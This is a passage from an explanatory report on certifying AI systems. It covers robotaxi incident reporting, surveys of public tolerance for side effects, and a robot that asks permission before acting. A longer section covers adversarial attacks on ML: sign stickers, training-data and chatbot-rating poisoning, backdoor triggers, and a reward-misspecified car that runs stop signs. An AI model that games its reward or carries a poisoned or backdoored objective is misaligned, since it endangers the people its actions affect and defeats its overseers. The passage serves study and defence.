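That is useful evidence about collisions with stalled cars, but not about delays to emergency crews or other people. Reviewing stops one at a time can also miss their combined effect. A power cut that put out traffic lights across a district could strand dozens of cars at once and cause a much worse traffic jam than reviewers would expect from any single stop.

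Crashes trigger most official reports. When NHTSA opened an inquiry in October 2023 into how Cruise cars behaved around pedestrians, it had two injury reports that Cruise had submitted under a standing order. It learned of two more incidents from videos posted online, which showed cars encroaching on pedestrians in crossings. NHTSA did not know how many other cases there were.

Cruise's own records later filled part of that gap. NHTSA had analysed 2,759 reports by the time it closed the inquiry in January 2025, after Cruise had stopped operating. ABC News' *NHTSA closes preliminary investigation into General Motors' Cruise robotaxis* states that 1,113 of them involved a "pedestrian conflict", and that a Cruise car hit a pedestrian in five of those. That is more than 200 recorded conflicts for every collision with a pedestrian. Many of the conflicts may have been trivial, but a regulator who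 saw only the collisions could not have checked.

The Waymo violations became public partly because Austin's school buses carry cameras and the district reported what they recorded. A pedestrian who jumps back from a crossing usually has no recording, and a patient waiting for an ambulance may never learn that a driverless car delayed it. Companies could report the time and place of every stop that blocks a lane, so that fire and ambulance services could compare these reports with their own call-outs. Regulators would still have to decide which delays and near misses count as harm, which depends on what the people affected will accept.

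## Surveys and questions: finding out what people intend

To judge whether a machine's written requirements are the right ones, a certifier needs evidence of what people want. Engineers can get some of this evidence by surveying people or by building a machine that asks them questions before it acts.

Survey answers depend on who gives them. Passengers know how a ride feels, while pedestrians face dangers that passengers may never notice. Pilots and nurses know how their jobs are done in practice, including the parts nobody wrote down. Safety experts know about hazards too rare for most users to have seen, and regulators can make a preference a requirement. For example, a pharmacist who sends medicines by robot might never mention keeping the emergency exit clear, but a fire officer probably would.

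*Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023) analyses 325 public comments, mostly from people who seemed to have encountered automated cars as fellow road users. Commenters complained of erratic driving, of having no driver to make eye contact with at crossings, and of cars that blocked emergency vehicles. People who comment may be unusually unhappy, so the comments are more useful for finding missing requirements than for measuring how common a complaint is.

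### Tolerance for side effects

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, asked people how they felt about side effects that were unpleasant but not dangerous. They recruited 500 people through an online marketplace for small paid tasks and tested their English and familiarity with AI. From this group they invited 300 people over 30, because older participants are less likely to answer carelessly. After discarding incomplete and very fast responses, they had 180 responses to each of two surveys, one about a household robot and one about an automated car.

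| Side effect | Would tolerate it |
|---|---|
| Robot sprays water on the wall while cleaning the floor | 76.7% |
| Car drives fast through potholes, making the ride bumpy | 87.8% |
| Car brakes hard at stop signs | 57.2% |

On a scale from 1 to 5, the average tolerance was 3.06 for the robot and 3.17 for the car. About half the respondents in each survey said the side effects would not change their trust in the machine. Another 34 per cent in the robot survey and 43 per cent in the car survey said they might lose trust if the problems continued. About three-quarters were willing to put down a protective sheet for the robot, and more than nine in ten were willing to fit a sensor that slowed the car near potholes. Over 60 per cent of these volunteers would pay $10 for the sheet or $50 for the sensor.

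The question about braking described a sudden jolt for the passengers. Hard braking can also cause the car behind to crash into theirs, and someone who accepts a jolt has not agreed to that risk.

Engineers could not derive reward weights from these percentages either, because respondents did not say what they would give up to avoid each side effect. In a separate simulation, the researchers simply assigned a penalty of 2 to a bumpy ride and 5 to driving fast through a deep pothole. To base such numbers on a survey, they would have to ask, for example, how much extra journey time people would accept to avoid potholes. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* treats tolerance of side effects as different for each user, and suggests that someone might prefer a dirty rug to a robot that takes ten times as long because it goes around the rug.

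### What aviation professionals accept

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) surveyed aviation workers who use AI or are affected by it, and collected 231 valid responses over three weeks ending in January 2024 (Berlenga, 2025, *Ethics for AI in Aviation*). Respondents read about eight hypothetical uses of AI and rated their comfort, trust and acceptance from 1 to 7. The averages were 4.58 for comfort, 4.28 for trust and 4.34 for acceptance, all slightly above the midpoint of 4.

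The highest-rated use was assigning airlines to airport terminals, with an overall score of 4.88. The lowest-rated was an AI that takes over the work of air traffic controllers, for which comfort averaged 3.62. Respondents feared that controllers would lose their skills and be unable to step in if the system failed. This loss of skill would be a negative side effect that is easy to leave out of an objective, because a system rewarded for keeping aircraft apart would lose no reward as controllers got worse at the job.

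Of the 231 respondents, 171 (74 per cent) rejected at least one use by rating their acceptance between 1 and 3. (The report's summary and a press release from EASA (2025) both give the figure as about two-thirds.) Each person had eight chances to object, so the share could be this high even if far fewer people rejected any given use. If the answers were independent and every use equally unpopular, a rejection rate of about 16 per cent for each would produce the same total. Answers from one person are probably related, so the real average rejection rate may well be higher.

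When Berlenga sorted the reasons for rejection, 30 per cent concerned the AI system itself, 28 per cent its effects on people, and 6 per cent aviation safety. The last figure may understate concern about safety, since respondents who complained about a system's performance could also have been worried about safety. Respondents were much clearer about regulation, with at least 80 per cent wanting rules for each use where the agency asked about them.

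About 81 per cent of the respondents were men, and more than three-quarters were senior professionals. They can say a lot about cockpits and control rooms, but their answers do not represent the views of passengers or people living near airports. EASA planned a second survey for the general public.

### The Moral Machine

The best-known survey about automated cars is *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad and colleagues, 2018), which collected about 40 million decisions through an online game. Players saw a car that could not avoid killing someone and chose who should die. On average, they preferred to save people over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old, though the strength of these preferences varied between countries.

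Critics object that such dilemmas reveal little about ordinary driving. The game's player chooses between two certain outcomes and knows who everyone is. Uber's test car in Tempe never classified the woman in front of it as a pedestrian. Its designers needed to know how cautiously people wanted it to drive when it could not reliably identify what was ahead, and they could not learn that from a preference for saving the young.

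A popular preference may be one that a regulator should refuse to adopt. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) mentions a report in which a German government ethics commission proposed that cars should not use personal characteristics to choose victims in an unavoidable crash.

### A robot that asks before it changes things

Survey researchers have to guess which situations to ask about. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) have the robot work out which questions matter for its current task. The robot's model describes the world as a set of features, such as whether a door is open. The robot may change free features but must not change locked ones. It treats unknown features as locked until the user says otherwise.

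The robot can ask once about a limited number of features, *k*. In the basic version, it already knows one harmless plan and is looking for a better one:

1. It finds the best plan for each combination of permissions the user might give. If none of these plans would change a feature, there is no reason to ask about it.
2. For each set of *k* remaining features, it calculates the maximum regret, which is the most reward it could lose by asking about that set instead of another set of the same size.
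3. It asks about the set with the lowest maximum regret, then chooses the best plan that changes only what it has permission to change.

Suppose the hospital has closed route B, and the delivery robot can ask about two features. This time its model includes the emergency exit, but nobody has said whether the robot may block it.

| Route | Changes that need permission | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Long detour | None | 60 |
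| Past the ward | Props open a door | 75 |
| Route A | Blocks the exit | 80 |
| Through the ward | Props open the door and moves a trolley | 81 |

There are three pairs of features it could ask about.

| Robot asks about | Worst case for this choice | Reward it gets | Reward after asking about the best pair | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door and trolley | Only the exit is free | 60 | 80 | 20 |
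| Exit and trolley | Only the door and trolley are free | 60 | 81 | 21 |
| Exit and door | Only the door and trolley are free | 75 | 81 | 6 |

The robot therefore asks about the exit and the door, even though the fastest route would change the door and the trolley. If the hospital lets the robot change the door but not the exit, it goes past the ward and earns 75.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in a small grid world with ten carpets that the robot might dirty. It found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search in less time. A simpler method that built its question one step at a time often did nearly as well when *k* was small, but fell behind when the robot had more features to choose from.

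A robot may also start without any plan it knows to be harmless. For this case, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) have the robot ask about one feature at a time until it finds an acceptable plan or proves that none exists (*Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*). Suppose two routes both cross a carpet, but one also requires moving a box and the other requires opening a door. The chance of permission is 50 per cent for the carpet and 60 per cent each for the box and the door.

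If the robot asks about the carpet first, half the time the answer is no, which rules out both routes at once. Otherwise it asks about the box, and then about the door if it may not move the box. The average number of questions is

1 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.4) = 1.7.

A robot that begins with the box, because permission is more likely, needs 2.24 questions on average.

If no plan is acceptable, the robot stops and tells the user. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* objects that this approach does not suit a machine that must finish its task while keeping unavoidable side effects small. Engineers could still use the same calculation during design to decide what to ask users and safety experts.

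The method is attractive to a certifier because engineers can use shortcuts to choose the questions without making the robot less safe. A poor question only reduces the robot's reward, since the robot still changes nothing without permission. This protection covers only the features in the robot's model, so a robot whose model left out the exit would not ask before blocking it. The person answering must also understand what they are permitting. For example, someone could let a household robot leave a door open without realizing that the cat might get out.

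### Whether lower average harm is enough

Developers of automated cars often propose a simpler test of what people want, which is whether the cars cause less harm overall than human drivers. Engineers call this a positive risk balance. According to Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a law professor, Waymo and Cruise made it their main criterion when describing their safety to the public.

Koopman and Widen object that a lower death toll can hide risk moved from one group to another. They imagine cars that halve road deaths but double the number of pedestrians killed. Suppose 1,000 people a year die on a region's roads, 200 of them pedestrians. With the new cars, 500 die, 400 of them pedestrians. Deaths among everyone else fall from 800 to 100, but pedestrians, who may never have chosen to use the cars, are in twice as much danger.

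They would instead define acceptable safety as meeting a set of constraints. One could limit total risk, and others could limit the risk to particular groups or forbid certain behaviour. For example, they expect that people would consider it unreasonable to program a car to break the law by rolling through stop signs, even if this prevented enough rear-end collisions to reduce total harm.

A fair comparison with human drivers is also difficult. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, list choosing a like-for-like human baseline among the problems. An average that includes drunk drivers, for instance, sets a lower standard than most people would expect of a machine. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* adds that a software update could make a car more dangerous after it has passed the test.

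Supporters of the average can reply that delay also leads to deaths. In the example, keeping the new cars off the road means 500 more deaths every year, and the deaths of people inside cars matter just as much. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, see automated driving as a possible way to reduce injuries on American roads. Koopman and Widen themselves accept that some constraints might reduce a system's benefits, possibly even its overall safety.

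This reply is strong if the benefit is certain and the only choice is between running all the cars or none. Often a developer could keep the cars away from busy pedestrian areas while fixing the fault and still keep much of the benefit. The benefit is also hard to prove. If human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, an automated fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is no higher. Scanlon and colleagues point out that public crash reports don't include the mileage needed to calculate such rates.

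Sometimes, though, there may be no quick fix. The certifier would then have to weigh 200 more pedestrian deaths against 700 fewer deaths among everyone else, and could not make that choice from better crash data alone.

### Stated tolerance and informed acceptance

Asking the public to choose is also difficult, because people may not know enough about the risk to say whether they accept it. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes surveys by Tennant in the United States, Britain and ten EU countries. About half the respondents were uncomfortable with riding in automated cars or driving alongside them, and about 30 per cent were comfortable. The review also cites evidence that people who have encountered such cars are more willing to accept them. But a passenger learns almost nothing about a one-in-a-million risk of a crash from a hundred uneventful rides.

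Survey participants can find technical questions hard to answer. *What should AI see?* (2022) surveyed the public about what an automated car's AI should perceive, and one participant said they struggled to empathise with an AI. The researchers had to keep the questions understandable without hiding the complexity that made the answers useful.

The National Academies want the public to know the risks and benefits of machine learning in safety-critical systems, but do not urge people to trust it. They recommend that an independent, publicly funded body regularly publish safety results, much as other organizations publish car crash test results. People who had seen such results could give more informed answers than the participants in the tolerance survey, who had only a short description.

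Well-informed people would still disagree. In that survey, 57 per cent said they would tolerate hard braking and 43 per cent did not. A manufacturer could let each passenger choose how bumpy a ride to accept, but braking also affects the driver behind, who cannot change the settings. A majority vote would let people in cars impose risks on the smaller number who walk. Giving every affected group a veto would prevent that, but it would let one group block a change that would save hundreds of other people.

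## How adversarial attacks differ from misalignment

In an adversarial attack, someone tries to make the machine fail by manipulating its inputs, training data or surroundings, whereas the harms described so far can occur without anyone intending them. An attack and a misaligned objective can cause the same accident, but engineers need different tests and repairs for each.

### What attackers want, know and control

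*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current classification from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, access and knowledge.

An attacker may want to make a system unavailable, extract private information such as its training data, or make it produce wrong outputs, which NIST calls an integrity violation. For generative AI, such as chatbots, NIST adds the goal of getting round restrictions on harmful uses. Integrity violations matter most for systems such as cars and ventilators, and they make a system work against its intended objective and in favour of the attacker's. A misaligned system also works against its intended objective, but its behaviour need not benefit anyone.

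The kinds of integrity and availability attack differ in what the attacker must control.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Inputs to the finished model | The model misreads the altered inputs |
| Physical evasion | Objects that the sensors observe | The same, if the alteration survives changes in distance, angle and light |
| Availability poisoning | Part of the training data | The model gets worse at everything |
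| Targeted poisoning | Part of the training data | The model gets a few chosen inputs wrong |
| Backdoor poisoning | Part of the training data and some later inputs | The model fails whenever a chosen trigger appears |
| Model poisoning | The model's parameters | Any of the three kinds of poisoning above |

Early physical attacks used printed spectacle frames to fool face recognition, and black and white stickers to fool a road sign classifier.

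In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the model works, but may be able to send it inputs and see the answers. Recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 such queries. An attacker who cannot query the model can build an attack on a substitute, which often works on the target too. In a grey-box attack, the attacker knows more than in a black-box attack but less than in a white-box one. Engineers mostly use white-box attacks to test a system against the worst case.

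An evasion attack leaves a model's parameters fixed and adjusts its input to raise the loss, the same quantity that training lowers by adjusting the parameters. Suppose a simple model multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, adds up the results and classifies the image as a stop sign if the total is above zero. An attacker who knows the weights can change every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the total. Each change lowers the total by only 0.001, but together they lower it by 10. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by about 0.1. Neural networks are more complicated, but they respond to very small changes in roughly this way, so a network that is accurate under random noise can still fail under attack.

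### Adversarial training and its cost

The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced and Madry and colleagues developed. It looks for the parameters *θ* that achieve

min over *θ* of E[ max over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* of *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*), *y*) ].

Here *x* is an input, *y* is its label, *f* is the model and *L* is the loss. The attacker's change to the input is *δ*, and *ε* is the largest change allowed. E means the average over the training examples. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the examples as they are, and adversarial training minimises the average of the worst losses that an attacker could cause nearby. In practice, the program repeats these steps:

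1. It takes a labelled image and moves the pixels a little in the direction that raises the loss.
2. If the total change exceeds *ε*, it pulls the image back within the limit, then moves the pixels again.
3. After several rounds, it gives the altered image the original label and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on it.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured how much this protection reduces accuracy on unaltered images. It compared 186 adversarially trained models, published up to 2024, with models trained in the ordinary way. The adversarially trained models came from a public leaderboard that tests every model against the same four attack methods. The last column below compares each of them with an ordinary model of the same or a similar design.

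| Images and attack limit | Models | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy lost on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each colour value changes by up to 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, straight-line distance up to 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, up to 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, up to 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

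(CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain tiny images in 10 and 100 classes. ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.)

The most robust CIFAR-10 model under the 8/255 limit classified 93.6 per cent of unaltered images correctly and 75.28 per cent under attack. The best ordinary model classified 99.5 per cent of unaltered images correctly, so the robust model made almost 13 times as many mistakes on them. Some of that difference comes from the models' different designs. The comparison between similar designs is fairer but less exact, because Bunzel had to substitute a related design for about half the models.

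By these figures, if the ordinary model fails on every attacked image, the defended model makes fewer mistakes overall only when attackers alter more than about 7 per cent of all images. Few cars will face attacks that often. But an attacker can choose the moment when a mistake does most harm, so counting mistakes understates the value of the defence.

### Robustness certificates

Testing a model against attacks covers only the attacks that somebody tried. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting altered inputs, and Tramèr and colleagues later broke 13 published defences. Researchers therefore also look for robustness certificates, proofs that a model's output stays within set limits for every input in a defined neighbourhood.

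RBC Borealis' *Machine Learning Certification* describes a certificate as a statement with three blanks, for the property, the threshold and the range of inputs. Its example is a "model" that squares its input. A certificate that the output stays within 0.3 of 1 whenever the input does would be false, because an input of 1.2 gives 1.44, but it would be true if the input stayed within 0.14 of 1. Somebody has to decide whether 0.14 is enough, and RBC Borealis found little literature on how to choose these numbers or explain them to the people they affect.

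For a large network, checking every input exactly can take years. Randomised smoothing avoids this by classifying many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and choosing the most common answer. Let *p*_A be the probability of the most common answer, *p*_B the probability of the runner-up, and *σ* the amount of noise. The answer then cannot change within a distance of

(*σ*/2) × [Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B)],

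where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. As *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains, each converted probability can change by at most 1/*σ* for each unit of change in the image. The gap between the top two therefore closes at a rate of at most 2/*σ*, and dividing the gap by this rate gives the distance. If *σ* is 0.5 and the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the certified distance is about 0.64.

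Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly for a large network, so the program estimates them from samples, and a certificate can be wrong. *LipNeXt* (2026) puts the usual error rate below 0.1 per cent, says this takes thousands to tens of thousands of model runs per image, and describes even this rate as unsuitable where the guarantee must be absolute. It promotes a rival approach, in which engineers build the network so that its output cannot change faster than a known rate. A false certificate does not itself cause an accident, so the certificates' error rate is not directly comparable with the one in a billion allowed for critical subsystems.

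Certificates also cover only small changes to an input. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) gives results for an earlier method by Yang and colleagues, which measures distance by adding up the changes to every colour value. The method could certify correct answers for 69.8 per cent of CIFAR-10 images at a distance of 0.5, and for 29.2 per cent at a distance of 3. A distance of 3 equals turning three of an image's 3,072 colour values from zero to full, which is far less than a sticker on a sign changes.

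### Robust and still misaligned

Adversarial training changes neither the label *y* nor the loss *L* in its formula. Vassilev and colleagues describe the altered examples as keeping their "correct labels", which assumes the labels were correct to begin with.

Suppose people want the answer *y** for some input, but the label is *y*. If training succeeds completely, a certificate that the model answers *y* everywhere within *ε* of that input also proves that the model is wrong everywhere in that range. The health algorithm that used predicted spending to measure need could have had such a certificate. Small changes to a patient's record would barely have altered the predicted cost, and sick patients who got little care would still have ranked too low. Likewise, a certificate for the hospital robot's camera would help the robot take route A more reliably.

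The formula can also introduce an error, because it treats the original label as correct for every change up to *ε*. If *ε* is large enough to turn a 30 on a blurred speed limit sign into an 80, adversarial training will teach the model to keep classifying the sign as a 30.

A system can label an object correctly and still not do what people want. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) lists stop signs that a car should sometimes disregard, such as one on a shirt, one on an open gate, and one that a traffic officer is holding upside down. "Stop sign" is an accurate label for all of these, but a car that always recognised them and always stopped would block the road whenever it saw a pedestrian wearing such a shirt. The paper treats robustness and alignment as separate problems, and this example shows why progress on one may not help with the other.

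### Three reasons to run a stop sign

Three automated cars could fail to stop at the same junction for different reasons. The first doesn't detect the stop sign because somebody has put a sticker on it. The second misses the sign in fog unlike anything in its training data. The third detects the sign but has learned from its reward that stopping is not worth the delay.

The third car loses 1 point for each second of delay and 10,000 points for a collision. Stopping takes 4 seconds, so it loses 4 points. At a quiet junction, driving through carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of a collision and loses 1 point on average, so the car doesn't stop. At a busy junction, the risk is 1 in 100 and driving through loses 100 points on average, so the car stops. Engineers who tested it only in traffic would find nothing wrong. To make it stop at the quiet junction too, they would have to raise the collision penalty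 above 40,000 points or add a penalty for breaking the law.

To compare how often the failures recur, suppose a fleet passes a million stop signs a month and three in ten of the junctions are quiet. It passes the sign with the sticker 300 times and misses it every time. In the 2 per cent of passes made in fog, it misses one sign in 20.

| | Sticker | Fog | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Someone who wants the car to fail | Weather missing from the training data | Engineers who set the collision penalty too low |
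| Does the car detect the sign? | No | No | Yes |
| When it recurs | At that sign, until someone cleans it | In similar fog anywhere | At quiet junctions in all weather |
| Failures a month | 300 | 1,000 | 300,000 |
| Test that reveals it | Attacks on the detector, then drives past altered signs | Drives or simulations in fog | Comparing the rewards for stopping and driving on, or a test at an empty junction |
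| Repair | Clean the sign, then train on altered signs or add a map of stop signs | Train on foggy images, add a map, or keep the car off the road in fog | Correct the reward and retrain |

Each failure of the third car is less dangerous, because the car checks for traffic before driving on. Even so, 300,000 failures a month, each with a 1 in 10,000 risk of a collision, would cause about 30 collisions a month.

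The sticker and the fog cause detector failures, while the third car's failure comes from its reward, so fixing the detector would not fix the reward, or vice versa. Adversarial training against small image changes may not help in fog, because fog alters most of the image by more than the limits usually used in that training. A map of stop signs would help with both the sticker and the fog, since it does not depend on the camera.

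Investigators could tell the causes apart from the car's recordings and a few repeat drives:

1. They check whether the perception software reported a stop sign. If it did, the fault lies in the policy or some other part of the software that decides what to do.
2. If it did not, they clean the sign and drive past again in the same weather. If the car now detects it, the sticker was to blame.
3. If the car still misses the sign, they repeat the drive in clear weather.

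The causes can combine, for example when a sticker works only in poor light.

Attacks also change how engineers calculate risk. They can estimate how often a car will meet fog, but an attacker's choices have no fixed frequency. A car that fails in one situation in a million has a low average failure rate, but someone who can create that situation at will can make it fail every time. Security engineers therefore look for the worst case an attacker could cause, while safety engineers add up the risk over all the conditions they expect.

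### Stickers and real cars

Most studies of altered road signs test academic models. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models on sale in the United States. They reproduced three published attacks that hide a sign from the detector, and built each one using two different substitute models, which made six attacks. One car recognised only stop signs, two only speed limit signs, and one both, giving 30 combinations of attack, car and sign type. The researchers drove past each altered sign three times, at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park in sunny weather.

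In the original papers, these attacks fooled unfamiliar models 51.6 per cent of the time on average. On the real cars, 28 of the 30 combinations failed in every run. The other two hid the stop sign from the same car in every run. One of these two used an attack that had fooled unfamiliar academic models only 18.9 per cent of the time, while the attack with the highest published success rate, 89.8 per cent, fooled none of the cars.

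Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory may explain many of the failures. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. To hide a sign from a car with this kind of memory, an attack must work at every moment when the car might detect the sign. If there are ten independent moments and the attack works 90 per cent of the time at each, it hides the sign on only 35 per cent of drives. Memory makes it easier to fool a car with a fake sign, because one detection is enough. An attack that works 10 per cent of the time at each of the ten moments would make a fake sign register on 65 per cent of drives.

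But the cars' results do not follow this pattern.

| Car and sign | Attacks that succeeded | Does the car remember the sign? |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | 0 of 6 | No |
| Car 2, stop sign | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 2, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 3, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 4, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Car 1 had no memory but resisted every attack, and the only car that an attack fooled did have a memory. Something other than memory must have protected car 1, perhaps a detector very different from the substitute models.

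Later results for fake signs are consistent with the argument about memory. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a 97 per cent success rate against commercial cars, which displayed a 5 km/h limit or a children-crossing warning after passing an attack sign. The researchers drove past the sign ten times in each scenario.

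Both studies judged success by what the car displayed, not by how it drove. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier research in which attacks fooled a detector more than 70 per cent of the time but did not necessarily affect the complete driving system, which also tracks objects and plans a route. The studies also made few runs. An attack that failed in all three of its runs could still have a success rate as high as 63 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A manufacturer could not use these results to show that its car is secure, but they show that an attack's success against an academic model is a poor guide to its success on the road.

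Real attackers may not use such methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector for fraudulent web pages. Among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to evade it, mostly by cropping, masking or blurring images. A test for blurred images would cover blur caused by either an attacker or a dirty lens.

### Intentional and unintentional failures

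Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019), in *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, a joint document from Microsoft and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, list 17 ways in which machine learning can fail. Eleven are intentional, meaning that an adversary is trying to subvert the system. They include small changes to inputs, poisoning, stolen models and backdoors. The other six are unintentional:

- reward hacking
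- side effects
- distributional shift
- unaltered inputs that happen to fool the model
- common corruptions such as fog, noise and tilted images
- testing in unrealistic conditions

In seven of the eleven intentional failures, including stickers and poisoned data, the attacker does not break into anything in the traditional sense. Measures that keep intruders out of a computer would not stop someone from altering a road sign. Siva Kumar and colleagues also repeat an argument by Gilmer and colleagues that a car is more likely to encounter a stop sign the wind has knocked down than one an attacker has carefully altered. Engineers who prepare only for attackers may therefore neglect the more likely danger.

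The document defines an unintentional failure as one in which the system produces a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". This definition fits the car that has learned not to stop, but not the car in fog, whose detector is wrong. The unintentional category therefore combines misalignment with ordinary error, and a company that used it to assign work would still have to separate the two.

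Standards bodies divide the work in a similar way. For road vehicles, ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity, ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, and ISO 21448 covers hazards from functions that work as designed but are inadequate for the situation. NIST plans to update its guidance on responding to computer incidents. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and a possible Part B on harm from misuse, malfunction or other unintended actions.

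NIST's proposed line differs slightly from Microsoft's. Misuse would go into Part B with the accidents, even though it is usually deliberate, because the user harms others with the system instead of attacking it. The organisation responding to an incident may not know at first which part applies. If a car runs a stop sign, for example, the incident could belong in either part until someone inspects the sign for tampering.

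### Where attacks and misalignment meet

One explanation for adversarial examples makes them look like a result of misalignment. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) argues that images contain patterns that predict the right label but people do not notice or use. A network learns these patterns because they lower the loss, and an attacker can change them without altering what a person sees.

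To test this, they changed each training image slightly so that an ordinary network would mistake it for another class, and labelled it as that class. To a person, the new dataset looked mislabelled. They then trained a new network on it, which did well on normal images with correct labels. The slight changes must therefore have contained information useful for classifying real images.

On this account, the network did what its training rewarded. People wanted it to recognise signs by the shapes and colours they use, but the loss did not include this requirement. Adversarial training then repairs the objective by adding the requirement that small changes should not alter the answer. This is a persuasive account of the weakness's origin, though Vassilev and colleagues mention it only as a possible explanation. Distinguishing adversarial attacks from misalignment remains useful because the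 added requirement covers only small changes, and because the weakness does little harm until an attacker or a change in conditions disturbs the pattern the network relies on.

Misalignment also resembles an adversarial attack when engineers train a policy on a learned reward model, a network that predicts how highly people would rate the policy's behaviour. The model's score is the true value plus an error, so training the policy to score highly tends to select behaviour with a large positive error, much as an attacker searches for inputs that a classifier gets wrong.

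Suppose a reward model scores manoeuvres that are all equally good, with random errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 10 manoeuvres will be overrated by about 1.5 on average, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 by about 3.2. The model is equally accurate in both cases, but a policy that picks the top score from more manoeuvres tends to pick one with a larger error. The average error on randomly chosen manoeuvres would not reveal this.

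Although the search resembles an attack, nobody intends it to do harm, and no *ε* limits how far it can go. A certificate that covers small changes to the reward model's inputs offers little protection against a policy that moves to completely unfamiliar behaviour. This is one reason to keep a policy close to a known one, as Liu and colleagues do. Engineers could also adapt adversarial training by adding behaviour that scores suspiciously well to the reward model's training data. But somebody would have to judge each new behaviour, whereas adversarial training can reuse existing labels because a slightly altered stop sign is still a stop sign.

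A poisoning attack can cause misalignment. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment on a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. By adding malicious examples at a rate of 8 per cent, researchers changed the dose for half the patients by 75 per cent. For a patient who should take 5 milligrams a day, that would mean about 1.2 or 8.8 milligrams. The training algorithm worked properly, but an attacker had chosen some of the data it fitted. Vassilev and colleagues note that attackers can also poison the human ratings used to train a chatbot. The reward model then learns the attacker's preferences, and the chatbot is trained to satisfy them.

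A backdoor does this only in certain situations. In another experiment that Siva Kumar and colleagues describe, researchers trained a classifier to read a stop sign as a speed limit only when the sign had a particular sticker. If the first of the three cars had such a backdoor, cleaning the sign would prevent the next failure at that junction, but the same sticker would work on any other stop sign. Ordinary tests would not reveal the backdoor, because the model performs well until the sticker appears.

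Engineers may not be able to tell from the data whether anyone meant to cause a failure. Khaddaj and colleagues showed that, without assumptions about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a naturally occurring pattern in the data. A detector might fail on signs with a certain sticker because an attacker planted the association, or because such stickers happened to appear on mislabelled signs. Engineers could retrain the model on corrected data in either case, but after an attack they would also have to find out how the attacker got in.

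An attacker can exploit a misaligned objective without altering the model or deceiving its sensors. If the hospital robot's safe route is only one second faster than the route past the emergency exit, someone who wants to block the exit could make the robot switch by leaving a trolley that adds two seconds to the safe route. The robot would see the trolley and calculate both journey times correctly. A security engineer might respond by monitoring the corridor for trolleys, but a reward that penalized blocking the exit would also protect against a trolley left there by accident.

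## What certification rules, proofs and safety arguments establish

A certifier usually sees evidence that a system follows a standard, satisfies a mathematical property or meets a list of safety requirements. Even if all of this evidence is sound, a hospital robot can still block an emergency exit because no requirement prohibits it. The usefulness of a rule, proof or argument therefore depends on whether it tests the system's objective or assumes that the objective is right.

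Research on certification has mostly assumed that a system's loss or reward represents what people want. Tambon and colleagues reviewed 217 papers from 2015 to 2020 and grouped them under six topics: robustness, uncertainty, explainability, verification, safe reinforcement learning, and direct proposals for certification. None of these topics is about whether that assumption holds. Safe reinforcement learning comes closest because it adds safety constraints to the reward, but somebody still has to choose the constraints.

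The gap may be partly due to how Tambon and colleagues searched. They looked for papers that mentioned machine learning, safety and certification together, mainly in transport, so they would have missed work on reward design that never mentioned certification. They did recognise the problem, remarking in a passage on car standards that an algorithm can work "as it was trained to but not as we intended to".

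### Standards for road vehicles

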